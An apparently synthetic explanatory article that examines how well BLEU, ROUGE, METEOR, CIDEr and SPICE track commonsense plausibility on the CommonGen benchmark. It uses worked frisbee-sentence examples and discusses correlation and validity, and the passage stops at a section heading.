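# How well BLEU, CIDEr, SPICE and BERTScore measure the commonsense plausibility of generated text

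## Plausibility, and the task that tests it

Keyword-to-text generation is the task of writing a sentence that uses a given set of words. Given *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, a program should write a sentence that contains all four and describes something sensible. Researchers in natural language processing use the task to test everyday knowledge, because the four words do not specify who throws and who catches. They usually score the results automatically, using a metric that measures how closely the program's output matches references, which are sentences that people wrote from the same words. BLEU was originally developed for machine translation, and CIDEr and SPICE for image captioning. BERTScore, which is newer, compares numerical representations of words that a neural network computes, whereas BLEU compares the words themselves.

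A score from one of these metrics directly measures how closely the output resembles the references. It can be a poor guide to whether the output makes sense. Finding out how often this happens requires a definition of making sense that does not depend on the references.

### What counts as plausible

Commonsense plausibility is the degree to which people judge that a sentence describes something that could ordinarily happen. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, also treats it as a matter of degree. Using a fork, for example, is more plausible than eating one, and a person breathing air is more plausible than a dentist breathing helium. Porada adds that plausibility concerns how likely an event is in the world, which differs from how often it appears in text. People breathe far more often than they die, but writers mention dying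 more often because breathing is usually too ordinary to report.

The definition ends with "as people judge it" because no other standard is available. Clinciu, Gkatzia and Mahamood, in *It's Common Sense, isn't it?*, note that everyone understands what common sense is, but that it is hard to define because so much depends on context. In practice, researchers give raters a scale. Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?*, used five levels, from answers that are illogical or nonsensical to answers that reflect how people typically think and behave.

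Several other properties often accompany plausibility and can be mistaken for it. Grammaticality is the easiest to separate. "A dog throws a frisbee" is grammatical but implausible. The example comes from *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that most research on this question relies on. One of its paid reference writers wrote "The man clean the window on the ladder stand by using squeegee", which is ungrammatical but describes an ordinary event.

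Coverage is the share of the given words that appear in the output in any inflected form, so *catches* counts for *catch*. It is easy to compute but has little to do with whether the output makes sense. "The woman opened the door with an invisible man who danced tango" has full coverage of *open*, *man* and *door*. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues had a language model write sentences like this, fluent and complete but without common sense, as foils in their four-language benchmark. A plausible sentence can also have low coverage. One of the weaker systems that Lin and colleagues tested received *give*, *lay*, *massage* and *table* and returned "A man chatting at the table", which has a coverage of 25% because it uses only *table*.

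Plausibility is also distinct from factual truth. "The mayor of Ottawa missed her bus this morning" is plausible, though it may well be false. Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024) state in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* that they do not consider truth when measuring plausibility. A related distinction separates common sense from encyclopedic knowledge. The instructions to crowd workers in *CRoW* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense reasoning in practical tasks, count "Lemons are sour" as common sense but exclude the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, which anybody can look up.

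BLEU and similar metrics compute a sentence's similarity to a reference. Two of the people who wrote references for *hand*, *hold*, *walk* and *water* described a couple holding hands beside the water. A third wrote "The girl is walking holding in her hand a bottle of water." All three sentences make sense, but if the first two were the only references, a program that wrote the third would score poorly because that sentence describes a different scene.

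Typicality is harder to separate from plausibility, because there is no sharp line between them. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) use a set of sentences that differ in one word. In the typical version, a doctor discovers the cure for a disease. Another version, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", is unusual but possible, and a third, in which a stamp discovers the cure, is impossible. Eichel and Schulte im Walde would call the guest version plausible. Their own examples are eating a strawberry, a pebble and a skyscraper, and they count eating a pebble as plausible, though much less so than eating a strawberry. *STRIVE* (2026), a recent study of graded plausibility, treats plausibility as much closer to typicality. Its rules require that any implausibility come from a mismatch between a person's social role and the action, and they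 exclude examples based on physical inability, such as an infant lifting heavy equipment. Some researchers would therefore consider a sentence about an infant lifting a crane a clear example of implausibility, but *STRIVE*'s rules would exclude it.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories, illustrated by ways of chilling a drink: with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (inconceivable). The word "ordinarily" in the definition above implies that an unusual but possible event should score lower than a common one and clearly higher than an impossible one. It does not set the exact point between ice and fire where plausibility ends, and there may be no such point. This ordering fits the CommonGen task, where the goal is to describe common scenes from daily life, with the most plausible scenario preferred to less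 realistic ones.

Plausibility also depends on context, which creates another kind of hard case. "The Statue of Liberty steps off its pedestal and wades ashore" is absurd as a news report but unremarkable in the synopsis of a film in which the statue has come to life. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, measured this effect. They drew 200 sentences from five datasets of supposedly impossible, implausible or nonsensical English, had two language models write a short context for each, and asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 how much sense the sentence made before and after reading the context. The average rose from about 3.9 to about 5.4. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 once a context explained that flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run. Some contexts appealed to fantasy or a story, but more named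 a specific setting in which the sentence would fit. A few sentences, such as one about eggplants dropping by malls, stayed nonsensical whatever context the models supplied.

Context can also make an ordinary sentence implausible. *CRoW* includes final turns of dialogue that nobody would have said at that point in the conversation, although the same sentence might be fine by itself. Plausibility is therefore always relative to some assumed setting. Keyword-to-text outputs usually come without a setting, and the reasonable convention is to read them as descriptions of the everyday world, where the walking statue is implausible. Raters will not all follow that convention equally well, since some will imagine a setting, such as a film, in which the statue could walk.

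### The CommonGen task

CommonGen gives a program a concept set, an unordered collection of nouns and verbs, and requires a simple grammatical sentence that uses all of them and describes a common scene. Arbitrary words would make a poor test because they may be too unrelated to form a sensible scene, and Lin and colleagues give *apple*, *fold* and *rope* as an example. They therefore took their concept sets from the captions of photographs and video clips, reasoning that words in the same caption belong to a scene that somebody saw. They kept the caption words that also occur in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, and counted how many captions contained each combination of three, four or five of these words.

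Sampling by frequency alone gave them a lopsided collection, so they weighted each concept set *x* by a score:

score(*x*) = (number of different captions that contain all of *x*) × (distinct words in those captions ÷ total words in those captions) × ρ(*x*)

The middle factor is larger when the captions vary in vocabulary, which suggests that the words in *x* appear in a variety of scenes. The factor ρ(*x*) is the total number of concept sets divided by the number that contain the most widespread word in *x*, so it lowers the score of sets that contain a very common word. Because it relies on captions, CommonGen mostly covers things a camera can record. A metric that did well on it might still do badly on sentences about laws or negotiations.

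Captions also supplied the training sentences. For testing, Lin and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write new references, since large language models might already have seen the captions. The researchers asked the workers to imagine looking at a picture or video, prefer the simple present and the active voice, avoid personal pronouns as subjects, and stay within 20 words. Workers also had to state the everyday knowledge behind each sentence. To remove poor contributors, the researchers checked for missing words, explanations of suspicious length, and sentences to which GPT-2, an early language model, assigned very low probability. They also replaced concept sets for which most of the references made no sense. All this pushes the references towards short, conventional sentences, presumably by design.

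The test data consist of 1,497 concept sets, about half with four words and half with five, and 7,644 references, or 5.11 per set. Lin and colleagues settled on roughly five after finding that the typical similarity among a set's references stopped changing at about the fifth. That is decent evidence that a sixth worker's sentence would resemble the others about as much as the fifth did, but weaker evidence that five sentences cover all the sensible scenes.

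In CommonGen, no two words that appear together in a test word set appear together in any training word set. About 9% of the test words do not appear in the training sets at all. For example, one test set contains *pear*, *basket*, *pick*, *put* and *tree*, but *pear* never appears in the training sets, and *pick* and *basket* never appear in the same one. A model has to infer what people do with pears from examples about apples and other fruit. This separation applies only to CommonGen's own training data, so a model already trained on a large part of the web has seen text about pears in baskets.

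### Three sentences about a frisbee

The standard example of the task is the concept set *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch*, *throw*. Three sentences written from these concepts are enough to show where a metric can go wrong.

- Reference: "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it"
- Swapped sentence: "a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it"
- Reworded sentence: "the dog leaps to catch a frisbee thrown by the boy"

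Lin and colleagues give the reference as an example of a good answer. The swapped and reworded sentences are invented examples, not system outputs. All three sentences use every given word, so coverage is 100% for each and cannot explain any difference in score.

The swapped sentence contains the same ten words as the reference, with *man* and *dog* exchanged. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also uses pairs of plausible and implausible sentences that differ only in word order. The swapped sentence is not impossible, since a dog can fling a frisbee with a jerk of its head, and a generous rater might give it a 2 instead of a 1. But hardly anyone would rate it above the reworded sentence, which describes an ordinary afternoon in a park and shares only *dog*, *a* and *frisbee* with the reference in the same form. Three sentences can show that a metric can fail, but measuring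 how often it fails requires ratings of many sentences.

### Correlation, and at what level

Researchers test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings. The three common correlation coefficients each range from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement).

- Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the pairs of score and rating fall on a straight line.
- Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks, so that only the order of the items matters.
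- Kendall's correlation takes every pair of items and, ignoring ties, subtracts the share that the two orderings arrange oppositely from the share that they arrange alike.

Lin and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to test whether the order in which workers saw the given words influenced the order in which they used them. The average correlation was −0.031, close enough to zero to indicate practically no influence.

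The choice of coefficient usually matters less than the choice of what to correlate. A system-level correlation compares each program's average metric score with its average human rating. A sentence-level correlation compares scores and ratings for individual sentences. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ. Three programs each wrote three sentences. People rated every sentence from 1 to 5, and a metric scored the same sentences, in the same order, from 0 to 100.

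| Program | People's ratings | Average rating | Metric's scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 30, 20, 10 | 20 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 40, 30, 20 | 30 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 50, 40, 30 | 40 |

When scores are averaged by program, the metric ranks C above B and B above A, as people do, and all three coefficients equal +1. Across the nine individual sentences, all three equal 0. Within each program, the metric ranks the sentences in exactly the reverse of people's order. It would therefore work well for choosing a program, but anyone who used it to pick the best of several candidate sentences from program C would choose the worst one every time.

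Real data are rarely so neat, but the pattern is common because averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of the error. System-level figures also tend to be based on few data points. With three programs, a metric that assigned scores at random would rank them correctly one time in six. The correlations that Lin and colleagues report for CommonGen are system-level.

Sentence-level correlations are hard to interpret because raters disagree. In the study by Olsen and Padó, Kendall's correlation between the two raters of the same sentence was only 0.164. Their sentences were deliberately strange, and raters should agree more about everyday ones, but Eichel and Schulte im Walde also found more disagreement about implausible events than about plausible ones. A metric is unlikely to match a rater much better than other raters do, so a low sentence-level correlation may reflect noisy ratings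 as well as a bad metric. Averaging several raters' scores for each sentence helps to tell the two apart.

### When a metric is valid

A metric of plausibility is valid if its scores rise with plausibility and do not merely follow something else. Porada sets out the general idea, which comes from the social sciences, with the example of two thermometers. Nobody observes the energy of the molecules directly. Each reading *x* depends on the true temperature τ and on some error:

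*x*₁ = *w*₁τ + ε₁ and *x*₂ = *w*₂τ + ε₂

When two working instruments measure the same thing, their readings rise and fall together. This agreement is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that the readings don't track an unrelated quantity. A thermometer that responded to humidity would lack discriminant validity, even if it looked accurate in a place where hot days are usually humid.

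For a metric of generated sentences one can write, in the same spirit,

score = *a* · plausibility + *b* · coverage + *c* · similarity of wording + error

A valid metric has a large *a*, with *b* and *c* close to zero. A correlation alone does not show which term produces it. Weak programs tend to both leave words out and write nonsense, so a metric that responded only to coverage could still agree with people about which programs are better.

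CommonGen's results show how easily this could happen. Of the five systems that Lin and colleagues built without a pretrained language model, four covered between 49% and 64% of the given words. The seven built on pretrained models covered between 77% and 97%, and their sentences made considerably more sense. Counting the given words would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The exception is the fifth system without pretraining, a variant of the Levenshtein Transformer designed to impose required words on its output. It covered 94.5%, against 79.1% for GPT-2, but Lin and colleagues note that it tends to string frequent patterns together into nonsense that uses all the words.

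The solution is to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. Michaelov and colleagues did this to study the probabilities that language models assign to sentences. They paired possible events that involve an unrelated word (an explorer gives a car a parking ticket) with impossible events that involve a related one (a brake gives a car a parking ticket). Every model they tested assigned the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, which suggests that the probabilities depended more on how related the words were than on whether the event was possible.

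The frisbee sentences allow the same kind of check on a metric that uses references. The swapped sentence has the same coverage and vocabulary as the reference but is far less plausible, so it should score much lower than the reference. The reworded sentence is about as plausible as the reference despite the different wording, so it should score about the same. A valid metric must therefore score the reworded sentence well above the swapped one.

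## Word overlap: BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with the references. They differ mainly in what they divide the count by and how they treat word order. Lin and colleagues reported all three for every system they tested on CommonGen, but described them as measures of surface similarity and thought metrics designed for captions were more suitable.

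### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to spare machine translation researchers the time and cost of human evaluation. It compares texts by their n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words ("throws a frisbee" is a 3-gram). For each length from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision *p*ₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

With plain counting, a program could score well by repeating a word that is likely to be in the reference. The output "a a a a a" would get 5/5 against the frisbee reference, because every word of it occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference where it occurs most often. The frisbee reference contains *a* twice, so the output gets 2/5.

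The full score, usually called BLEU-4, is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. With several references, an n-gram may match any of them, and *r* is the length of the reference closest in length to the output. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short outputs. "A man throws a frisbee" contains only n-grams from the reference, so all four precisions are 1, although it leaves out the dog and the catch. It has five words against the reference's ten, so the penalty cuts its score to e^(−1), or about 0.37. Recall, the share of the reference that the output reproduces, would be a more direct remedy. But it is hard to define over several references, as *Re-evaluating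 the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) points out, and a good sentence need not contain the words of all of them.

As originally defined, BLEU scores a whole test set. It adds up the matches and the lengths over all the sentences before dividing. The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

### The frisbee sentences

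The table gives the counts for the test sentences against the single reference, "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it".

| Sentence | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped: "a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" | 10/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 0.49 |
| Reworded: "the dog leaps to catch a frisbee thrown by the boy" | 3/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

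Neither sentence is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both. The swapped sentence scores (1 × 5/9 × 3/8 × 2/7)^(1/4), or about 0.49. The reworded sentence shares no triple or quadruple with the reference, so it scores zero. A valid metric of plausibility would rank the reworded sentence higher. A score of 0.49 would not look suspicious, either. On CommonGen, the best system Lin and colleagues tested scored 0.32, and the human-written sentences scored 0.46 against one another. Those figures cover a whole test set with several references, so the comparison is loose.

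The zero is partly an artefact of how BLEU multiplies the precisions, which makes the whole score zero if any one n-gram length has no match. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) name zero and low counts for longer n-grams as one reason BLEU does worse on single sentences and with single references. The problem disappears over a whole test set, since at least one sentence will contain a matching four-word sequence. For single sentences, researchers use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values.

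Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven smoothing methods. One adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for pairs, triples and quadruples. It gives the reworded sentence (3/11 × 2/11 × 1/10 × 1/9)^(1/4), about 0.15, but also raises the swapped sentence to 0.56. Another, used in the official scoring program of the US standards agency NIST, counts the first length with no matches as half a match and the next as a quarter. It gives the reworded sentence 0.08 and leaves the swapped one at 0.49. In their tests on translations into English, smoothing raised the average sentence-level Kendall correlation with human judgments from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236, which is still weak agreement.

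Stemming, which strips endings so that *catches* and *catch* count as the same word, helps even less. It raises the reworded sentence's single-word matches from 3/11 to 4/11, or to 5/11 if the program also maps *thrown* to *throw*. The reworded sentence still has no matching three-word sequence, so its unsmoothed BLEU remains 0. The swapped sentence already matches every word, so its score doesn't change.

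Adding sensible references can change the order, but whether it does depends on how they happen to be worded. Suppose a second person had written "the dog jumps to catch a frisbee thrown by a girl". The reworded sentence would then match 8/11, 6/10, 4/9 and 3/8 and score 0.52, just ahead of the swapped sentence. If the second person had instead written "a dog catches the frisbee that a man throws", the reworded sentence would still score 0, and the swapped sentence would rise to 0.52 because the new reference contains the pair "a dog".

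Punctuation can also change the score. If the sentences end in full stops and the program counts each full stop as a word, the swapped sentence's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Published papers often differed in such choices, so *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) recommended a fixed way of splitting text into words. It showed that these differences often shift scores by more than the gains reported for new methods.

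### ROUGE and METEOR

Chin-Yew Lin designed ROUGE to evaluate automatic summaries, where leaving out content is a serious fault. ROUGE-2 therefore measures recall, the number of matching adjacent word pairs divided by the number of pairs in the reference. The swapped sentence scores 5/9, or 0.56, and the reworded sentence scores 1/9, or 0.11.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is LCS, the reference has *m* words and the output has *n*, then

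*R* = LCS/*m*, *P* = LCS/*n*, and ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)*RP* / (*R* + β²*P*)

where a large β makes the score practically equal to the recall *R*. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, illustrates the advantage with an exchange of roles. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", because each shares only the pair "the gunman". ROUGE-L, with β = 1, gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

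That distinction, which a plausibility metric seems to need, fades as sentences get longer. In the swapped frisbee sentence, the subsequence leaves out only *dog* and *man*. The other eight words are in order, so the recall is 0.8. The reworded sentence has only "a frisbee" in the right order, so its recall is 0.2.

METEOR addresses several weaknesses of BLEU more directly. As Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, describe it, the program aligns each word of the output with at most one word of the reference. It first looks for identical words, then for words with the same stem, then for synonyms listed in WordNet, a lexical database. It combines precision *P* and recall *R* over the aligned words, with most of the weight on recall, and then subtracts a penalty for broken order:

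F = 10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*)

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³

score = F × (1 − penalty)

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. The swapped sentence has ten matches in five chunks: *a*, *dog*, *throws a frisbee and his*, *man*, and *catches it*. Its penalty is 0.5 × (5/10)³, or 0.0625, and its score is about 0.94. The reworded sentence gains a match between *catch* and *catches* and scores about 0.31, or 0.37 if the synonym step also links *thrown* with *throws*. METEOR therefore scores the reworded sentence higher than BLEU does, but reversing the roles lowers the METEOR score by only about six per cent.

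*Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version that adds a table of paraphrases, gives content words more weight than function words, and has a steeper order penalty for English. Its formula, taken literally, gives the swapped sentence 0.48 and an exact copy of the reference only 0.62, so the swap still lowers the score by less than a quarter. For their all-language version, Denkowski and Lavie fitted the weights to more than 100,000 human comparisons of translations, and the resulting weights favoured word choice over word order. This is sensible for translation, since readers can usually follow a sentence with the right words slightly out of place, but the swapped sentence has all the right words and its only fault is their order.

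METEOR improved on BLEU as a translation metric. On seven Chinese-to-English systems, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR had a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.964 with human ratings, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Single-word recall, which ignores word order, reached 0.941. For individual sentences, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.331.

### From overlap to plausibility

Researchers seldom spell out why overlap should indicate plausibility. The argument has to run roughly like this:

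1. The references are plausible.
2. Sentences that resemble plausible sentences tend to be plausible.
3. Shared n-grams measure resemblance.

So a sentence that shares many n-grams with the references is probably plausible.

The claim about the references is nearly true for CommonGen. Lin and colleagues disqualified 171 workers and kept 1,492, and a few bad references among thousands would hardly affect an average score.

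The argument works only if "resemble" means the same thing in both of the other premises. If sentences resemble each other when they describe similar events, we can reasonably expect a sentence that resembles a plausible one to be plausible, but shared n-grams are a poor measure of that resemblance. If sentences resemble each other when they use similar wording, n-grams measure this well enough, but similar wording doesn't give much assurance that the sentences are similarly plausible. The argument seems stronger than it is because a reader can switch from one sense of the word to the other.

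English shows who throws and who catches mostly through word order, so exchanging two nouns can reverse the roles and make the event implausible. This changes only a few n-grams, because each word belongs to at most *n* n-grams of length *n*. In a 20-word sentence, the longest that CommonGen's reference writers could write, exchanging two words breaks at most 4 of 19 pairs, 6 of 18 triples and 8 of 17 quadruples. If the sentence otherwise matches its reference, BLEU stays at about 0.73 or above. The exchange lowers BLEU less in longer sentences, though the event is just as implausible.

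The reworded sentence may be an unfair comparison because its whole construction differs from the reference. A closer one is "a boy throws a frisbee and the dog catches it", which also uses all four given words and changes only *man* to *boy* and *his* to *the*. Its 1- to 4-gram precisions are 8/10, 5/9, 3/8 and 1/7, which give a BLEU of 0.39, compared with 0.49 for the swapped sentence. The original METEOR also scores it lower, at 0.78 against 0.94, while ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L give the two sentences identical scores. None of these metrics scores the sensible sentence higher, even though both sentences are near-copies of the reference.

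N-gram overlap is no better at measuring plausibility in the event sense, because it is a loose measure even of wording. Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that if an output has *k* words and *b* matching pairs of adjacent words, it can be cut wherever a pair fails to match and the pieces shuffled without losing any matches, which gives (*k* − *b*)! orderings that score no lower. The swapped sentence has 5!, or 120, such orderings, including the reference itself. Another is "man catches it dog a throws a frisbee and his", which scores the same 0.49 as the swapped sentence, so BLEU by itself cannot distinguish a fluent but implausible sentence from word salad.

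Replacing an unmatched word with any other unmatched word also leaves BLEU unchanged, because neither adds a match. For example, "The dog votes to catch a frisbee eaten by the moon" has the same BLEU as the reworded sentence, with or without smoothing. A milder form of this problem occurs in real translations. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared two translations of a sentence about an Iranian minister boycotting a conference. One was garbled and never mentioned the boycott, while the other was clear but had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott". Their n-gram matches were similar, but two judges gave the garbled one 3 and 2 out of 5 for fluency and the clear one 5 and 4.

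Word overlap can still track plausibility on average, even if it misjudges particular sentences, depending on what kinds of mistakes the systems make. A weak system repeats itself, drops words and joins fragments that don't belong together, which lowers both n-gram overlap and plausibility. CommonGen's results fit this. The five systems without pretraining had BLEU-4 scores between 7 and 13 out of 100, and the pretrained ones between 18 and 32. BLEU also gives a low score to the Levenshtein variant that forces in the required words, which a simple count of those words misjudges. Its BLEU-4 is only 11.3, well below every pretrained system. METEOR does worse here, scoring that variant at 25.2, above the smaller pretrained T5 model's 23.9, probably because METEOR emphasizes recall and so rewards including the required words.

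This advantage shrinks once systems write fluently. Their remaining mistakes are more often like the frisbee one, grammatical but with the wrong participant, and their good sentences can differ from the references. Lin and colleagues compared six of their better systems and found a system-level correlation of 0.78 between BLEU-4 and a human ranking weighted by coverage, lower than for the other metrics they list. Because those systems varied widely in quality, this correlation gives little reason to trust BLEU for comparing systems that all write well.

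### What BLEU was for

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to help developers quickly separate good ideas from bad ones while building a translation system. Overlap with references is better evidence of quality in translation than in generation from keywords. A source sentence specifies who threw the frisbee, so all the references describe the same event and differ only in wording. A system given only four keywords can describe a different scene from every reference without making a mistake.

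BLEU has limits even in translation. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result, so it read well but was worded differently from the other entries. Across all seven entries, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much of the meaning was conveyed (*R*² = 0.14). Without this entry, the figure was 87%. They concluded that BLEU suits tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not comparing systems that work in very different ways. CommonGen's systems include both small networks trained from scratch and large pretrained models, so BLEU is less suited to comparing them.

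In the broadest review, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He counted correlations of 0.85 or more as high and those between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium. He took these thresholds from medicine, where researchers test whether a convenient measure such as viral load can stand in for patients' health. For translation, the correlations were mostly medium or high at the system level but poor for individual texts. For other kinds of language generation, they were poor at both levels. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a diagnostic tool for translation systems, but not outside translation, on individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

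His review covers only papers published by mid-2017, before most of the systems tested on CommonGen existed, and its human evaluations measured various qualities, so it bears on plausibility only indirectly. But it does show that a good correlation in one setting may not hold in another. In ten yearly evaluations of English-to-German systems, all on news, the correlation between BLEU and human rankings ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013. Researchers still use BLEU to score single texts. *TensorBLEU* (2025), for example, offers a faster way to compute it sentence by sentence while a model is being trained.

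## Caption metrics: CIDEr and SPICE

CIDEr and SPICE score a description of an image by comparing it with descriptions of the same image that people wrote. Neither metric uses the image itself, so researchers can apply both to any text that has references. Like BLEU, CIDEr counts n-grams, but it weights them by rarity. SPICE is designed to compare who does what to whom, which is much closer to the error in the swapped sentence. USC-INK, the University of Southern California group that ran the CommonGen leaderboard, ranked systems by SPICE because it agreed best with human evaluation on CommonGen.

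### How CIDEr works

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure consensus, meaning how closely a sentence resembles the way most people describe an image. They distinguished consensus from quality, observing that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." One of their cartoon scenes shows two children, each with a ball. Most people wrote that Mike had a baseball and Jenny a basketball, but one wrote "Mike is sad that Jenny is leaving in five days." A consensus metric should give that sentence a low score, although it is plausible.

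The computation first reduces words to their stems, so that *fishes*, *fishing* and *fished* all become *fish*. It then counts the n-grams of each length from 1 to 4 and weights each count by rarity. The weight of n-gram *k* in sentence *s* is

*g*ₖ(*s*) = (count of *k* in *s* ÷ count of all n-grams in *s*) × ln(*N*/*d*ₖ)

where *N* is the number of images in the test set and *d*ₖ the number of images for which at least one reference contains *k*. This scheme is known as TF-IDF, short for term frequency and inverse document frequency. An n-gram that turns up for every image gets a weight of zero, and the weight grows as the n-gram becomes rarer.

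The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector, which is a list with one number per n-gram. CIDEr compares the output's vector with each reference's vector by cosine similarity. This equals 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when no n-gram has weight in both:

CIDErₙ = average over references of [*g*(output) · *g*(reference)] ÷ [‖*g*(output)‖ × ‖*g*(reference)‖]

The final score is the plain average of CIDEr₁, CIDEr₂, CIDEr₃ and CIDEr₄.

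A program could inflate its CIDEr score by repeating words with high weights. To prevent this, Vedantam and colleagues proposed a variant called CIDEr-D. It clips repeated n-grams much as BLEU does and multiplies the result by e^(−δ²/72), where δ is the difference in length between output and reference. It also drops stemming, so a program has to use the right form of each word. CIDEr-D then multiplies the score by 10.

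CommonGen uses this variant. RL4LMs, a software library for training language models, includes a version of CommonGen's scoring code in which *N* is the number of concept sets and a perfect score is 10. Lin and colleagues report 15.13 for their best system and 37.64 for human sentences scored against one another, so they must have multiplied the scores again, presumably by ten, which would make their maximum 100. Papers on image captions usually multiply by 100 instead of ten, so CIDEr scores above 100 are common there and are not comparable with CommonGen's.

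### The frisbee sentences and the given words

The swapped sentence has the same words as the reference in a different order, so their one-word vectors are identical and their cosine similarity is 1, whatever the weights are. One-word matches make up a quarter of the score, so they alone give the swapped sentence 2.5 points out of 10.

The rest of the score depends on weights computed from the whole test set. The table shows a rough calculation that uses a single reference and assumes that function words such as *a* and *his* weigh 0, *man* and *boy* weigh 1, all other words weigh 5, and all longer n-grams weigh the same. A word weighs 5 if it occurs in the references of about ten of CommonGen's 1,497 test concept sets. The table includes the near-copy about a boy from the discussion of BLEU.

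| Sentence | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | CIDEr-D (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 5.5 |
| Reworded | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| "a boy throws a frisbee and the dog catches it" | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 5.2 |

CIDEr-D ranks the swapped sentence first, as BLEU did. Other weights would change the scores but probably not the order of the swapped and reworded sentences, because the swapped sentence gets 2.5 points from single words alone, more than the reworded sentence's total. Restoring the stemming used in the original CIDEr lets *catch* match *catches* and raises the reworded sentence's score to about 1.9, still too low to change the order.

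The weights also favour the given words, for two reasons. Every reference for a concept set should contain all the given words in some form, so an output that uses them can match every reference, while a word that only one writer chose, such as *park*, can match only one. The given words also tend to be rare in the references for other sets. The 1,497 concept sets in the CommonGen test data contain 6,738 words, of which 1,248 are distinct, so a given word belongs to between five and six sets on average. Its weight would be about 5.6 if no other references used it, and is somewhat less because some do. A word that appears in the references of half the sets weighs only 0.7.

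In the rough calculation above, the four given words account for 99% of the squared length of the reference's one-word vector. The one-word part of CIDEr is therefore almost a measure of coverage of the given words, except that their inflections must match the reference. The list "dog frisbee catches throws" has a one-word cosine of 0.995 with the reference. After the penalty for being six words shorter than the reference, it scores 1.5, slightly more than the reworded sentence.

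Coverage of the required words also seems to affect the published results. Like METEOR, CIDEr gives a higher score to the Levenshtein variant that forces in those words (10.80) than to the smaller T5 model (9.40), which covers only 76.7% of them. The variant tends to produce nonsense, so CIDEr probably has the order wrong, but this isn't certain because Lin and colleagues did not include the smaller T5 in their human ranking.

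### How SPICE works

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) observes that n-gram overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for two sentences to mean the same thing. For example, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share a run of five words but describe very different pictures. The paper proposes comparing the propositions in the two sentences instead.

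SPICE first runs a dependency parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence are subjects, objects or modifiers of which others. A set of rules then turns the result into a scene graph, which records the objects in the scene, their attributes and the relations between them. The graph can be written as a list of tuples with one, two or three elements. For the girl on the tennis court, the list is

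- objects: (girl), (court)
- attributes: (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis)
- relations: (girl, on top of, court)

If there are several references, SPICE merges their graphs into one. It then counts the tuples that the output has in common with the references. Words match if they have the same dictionary form or if WordNet lists them as synonyms. A tuple has to match completely, because Anderson and colleagues thought that relations as common as *in* and *on* deserve no credit when they connect the wrong objects. If *m* tuples match, the output has *c* tuples and the references have *r*, then

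precision = *m*/*c*, recall = *m*/*r*, and SPICE = 2*m*/(*c* + *r*)

The last expression is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies between 0 and 1, though CommonGen reports it multiplied by 100. Unlike CIDEr, it doesn't depend on how common a word is in the rest of the test set.

### Parsing the frisbee sentences

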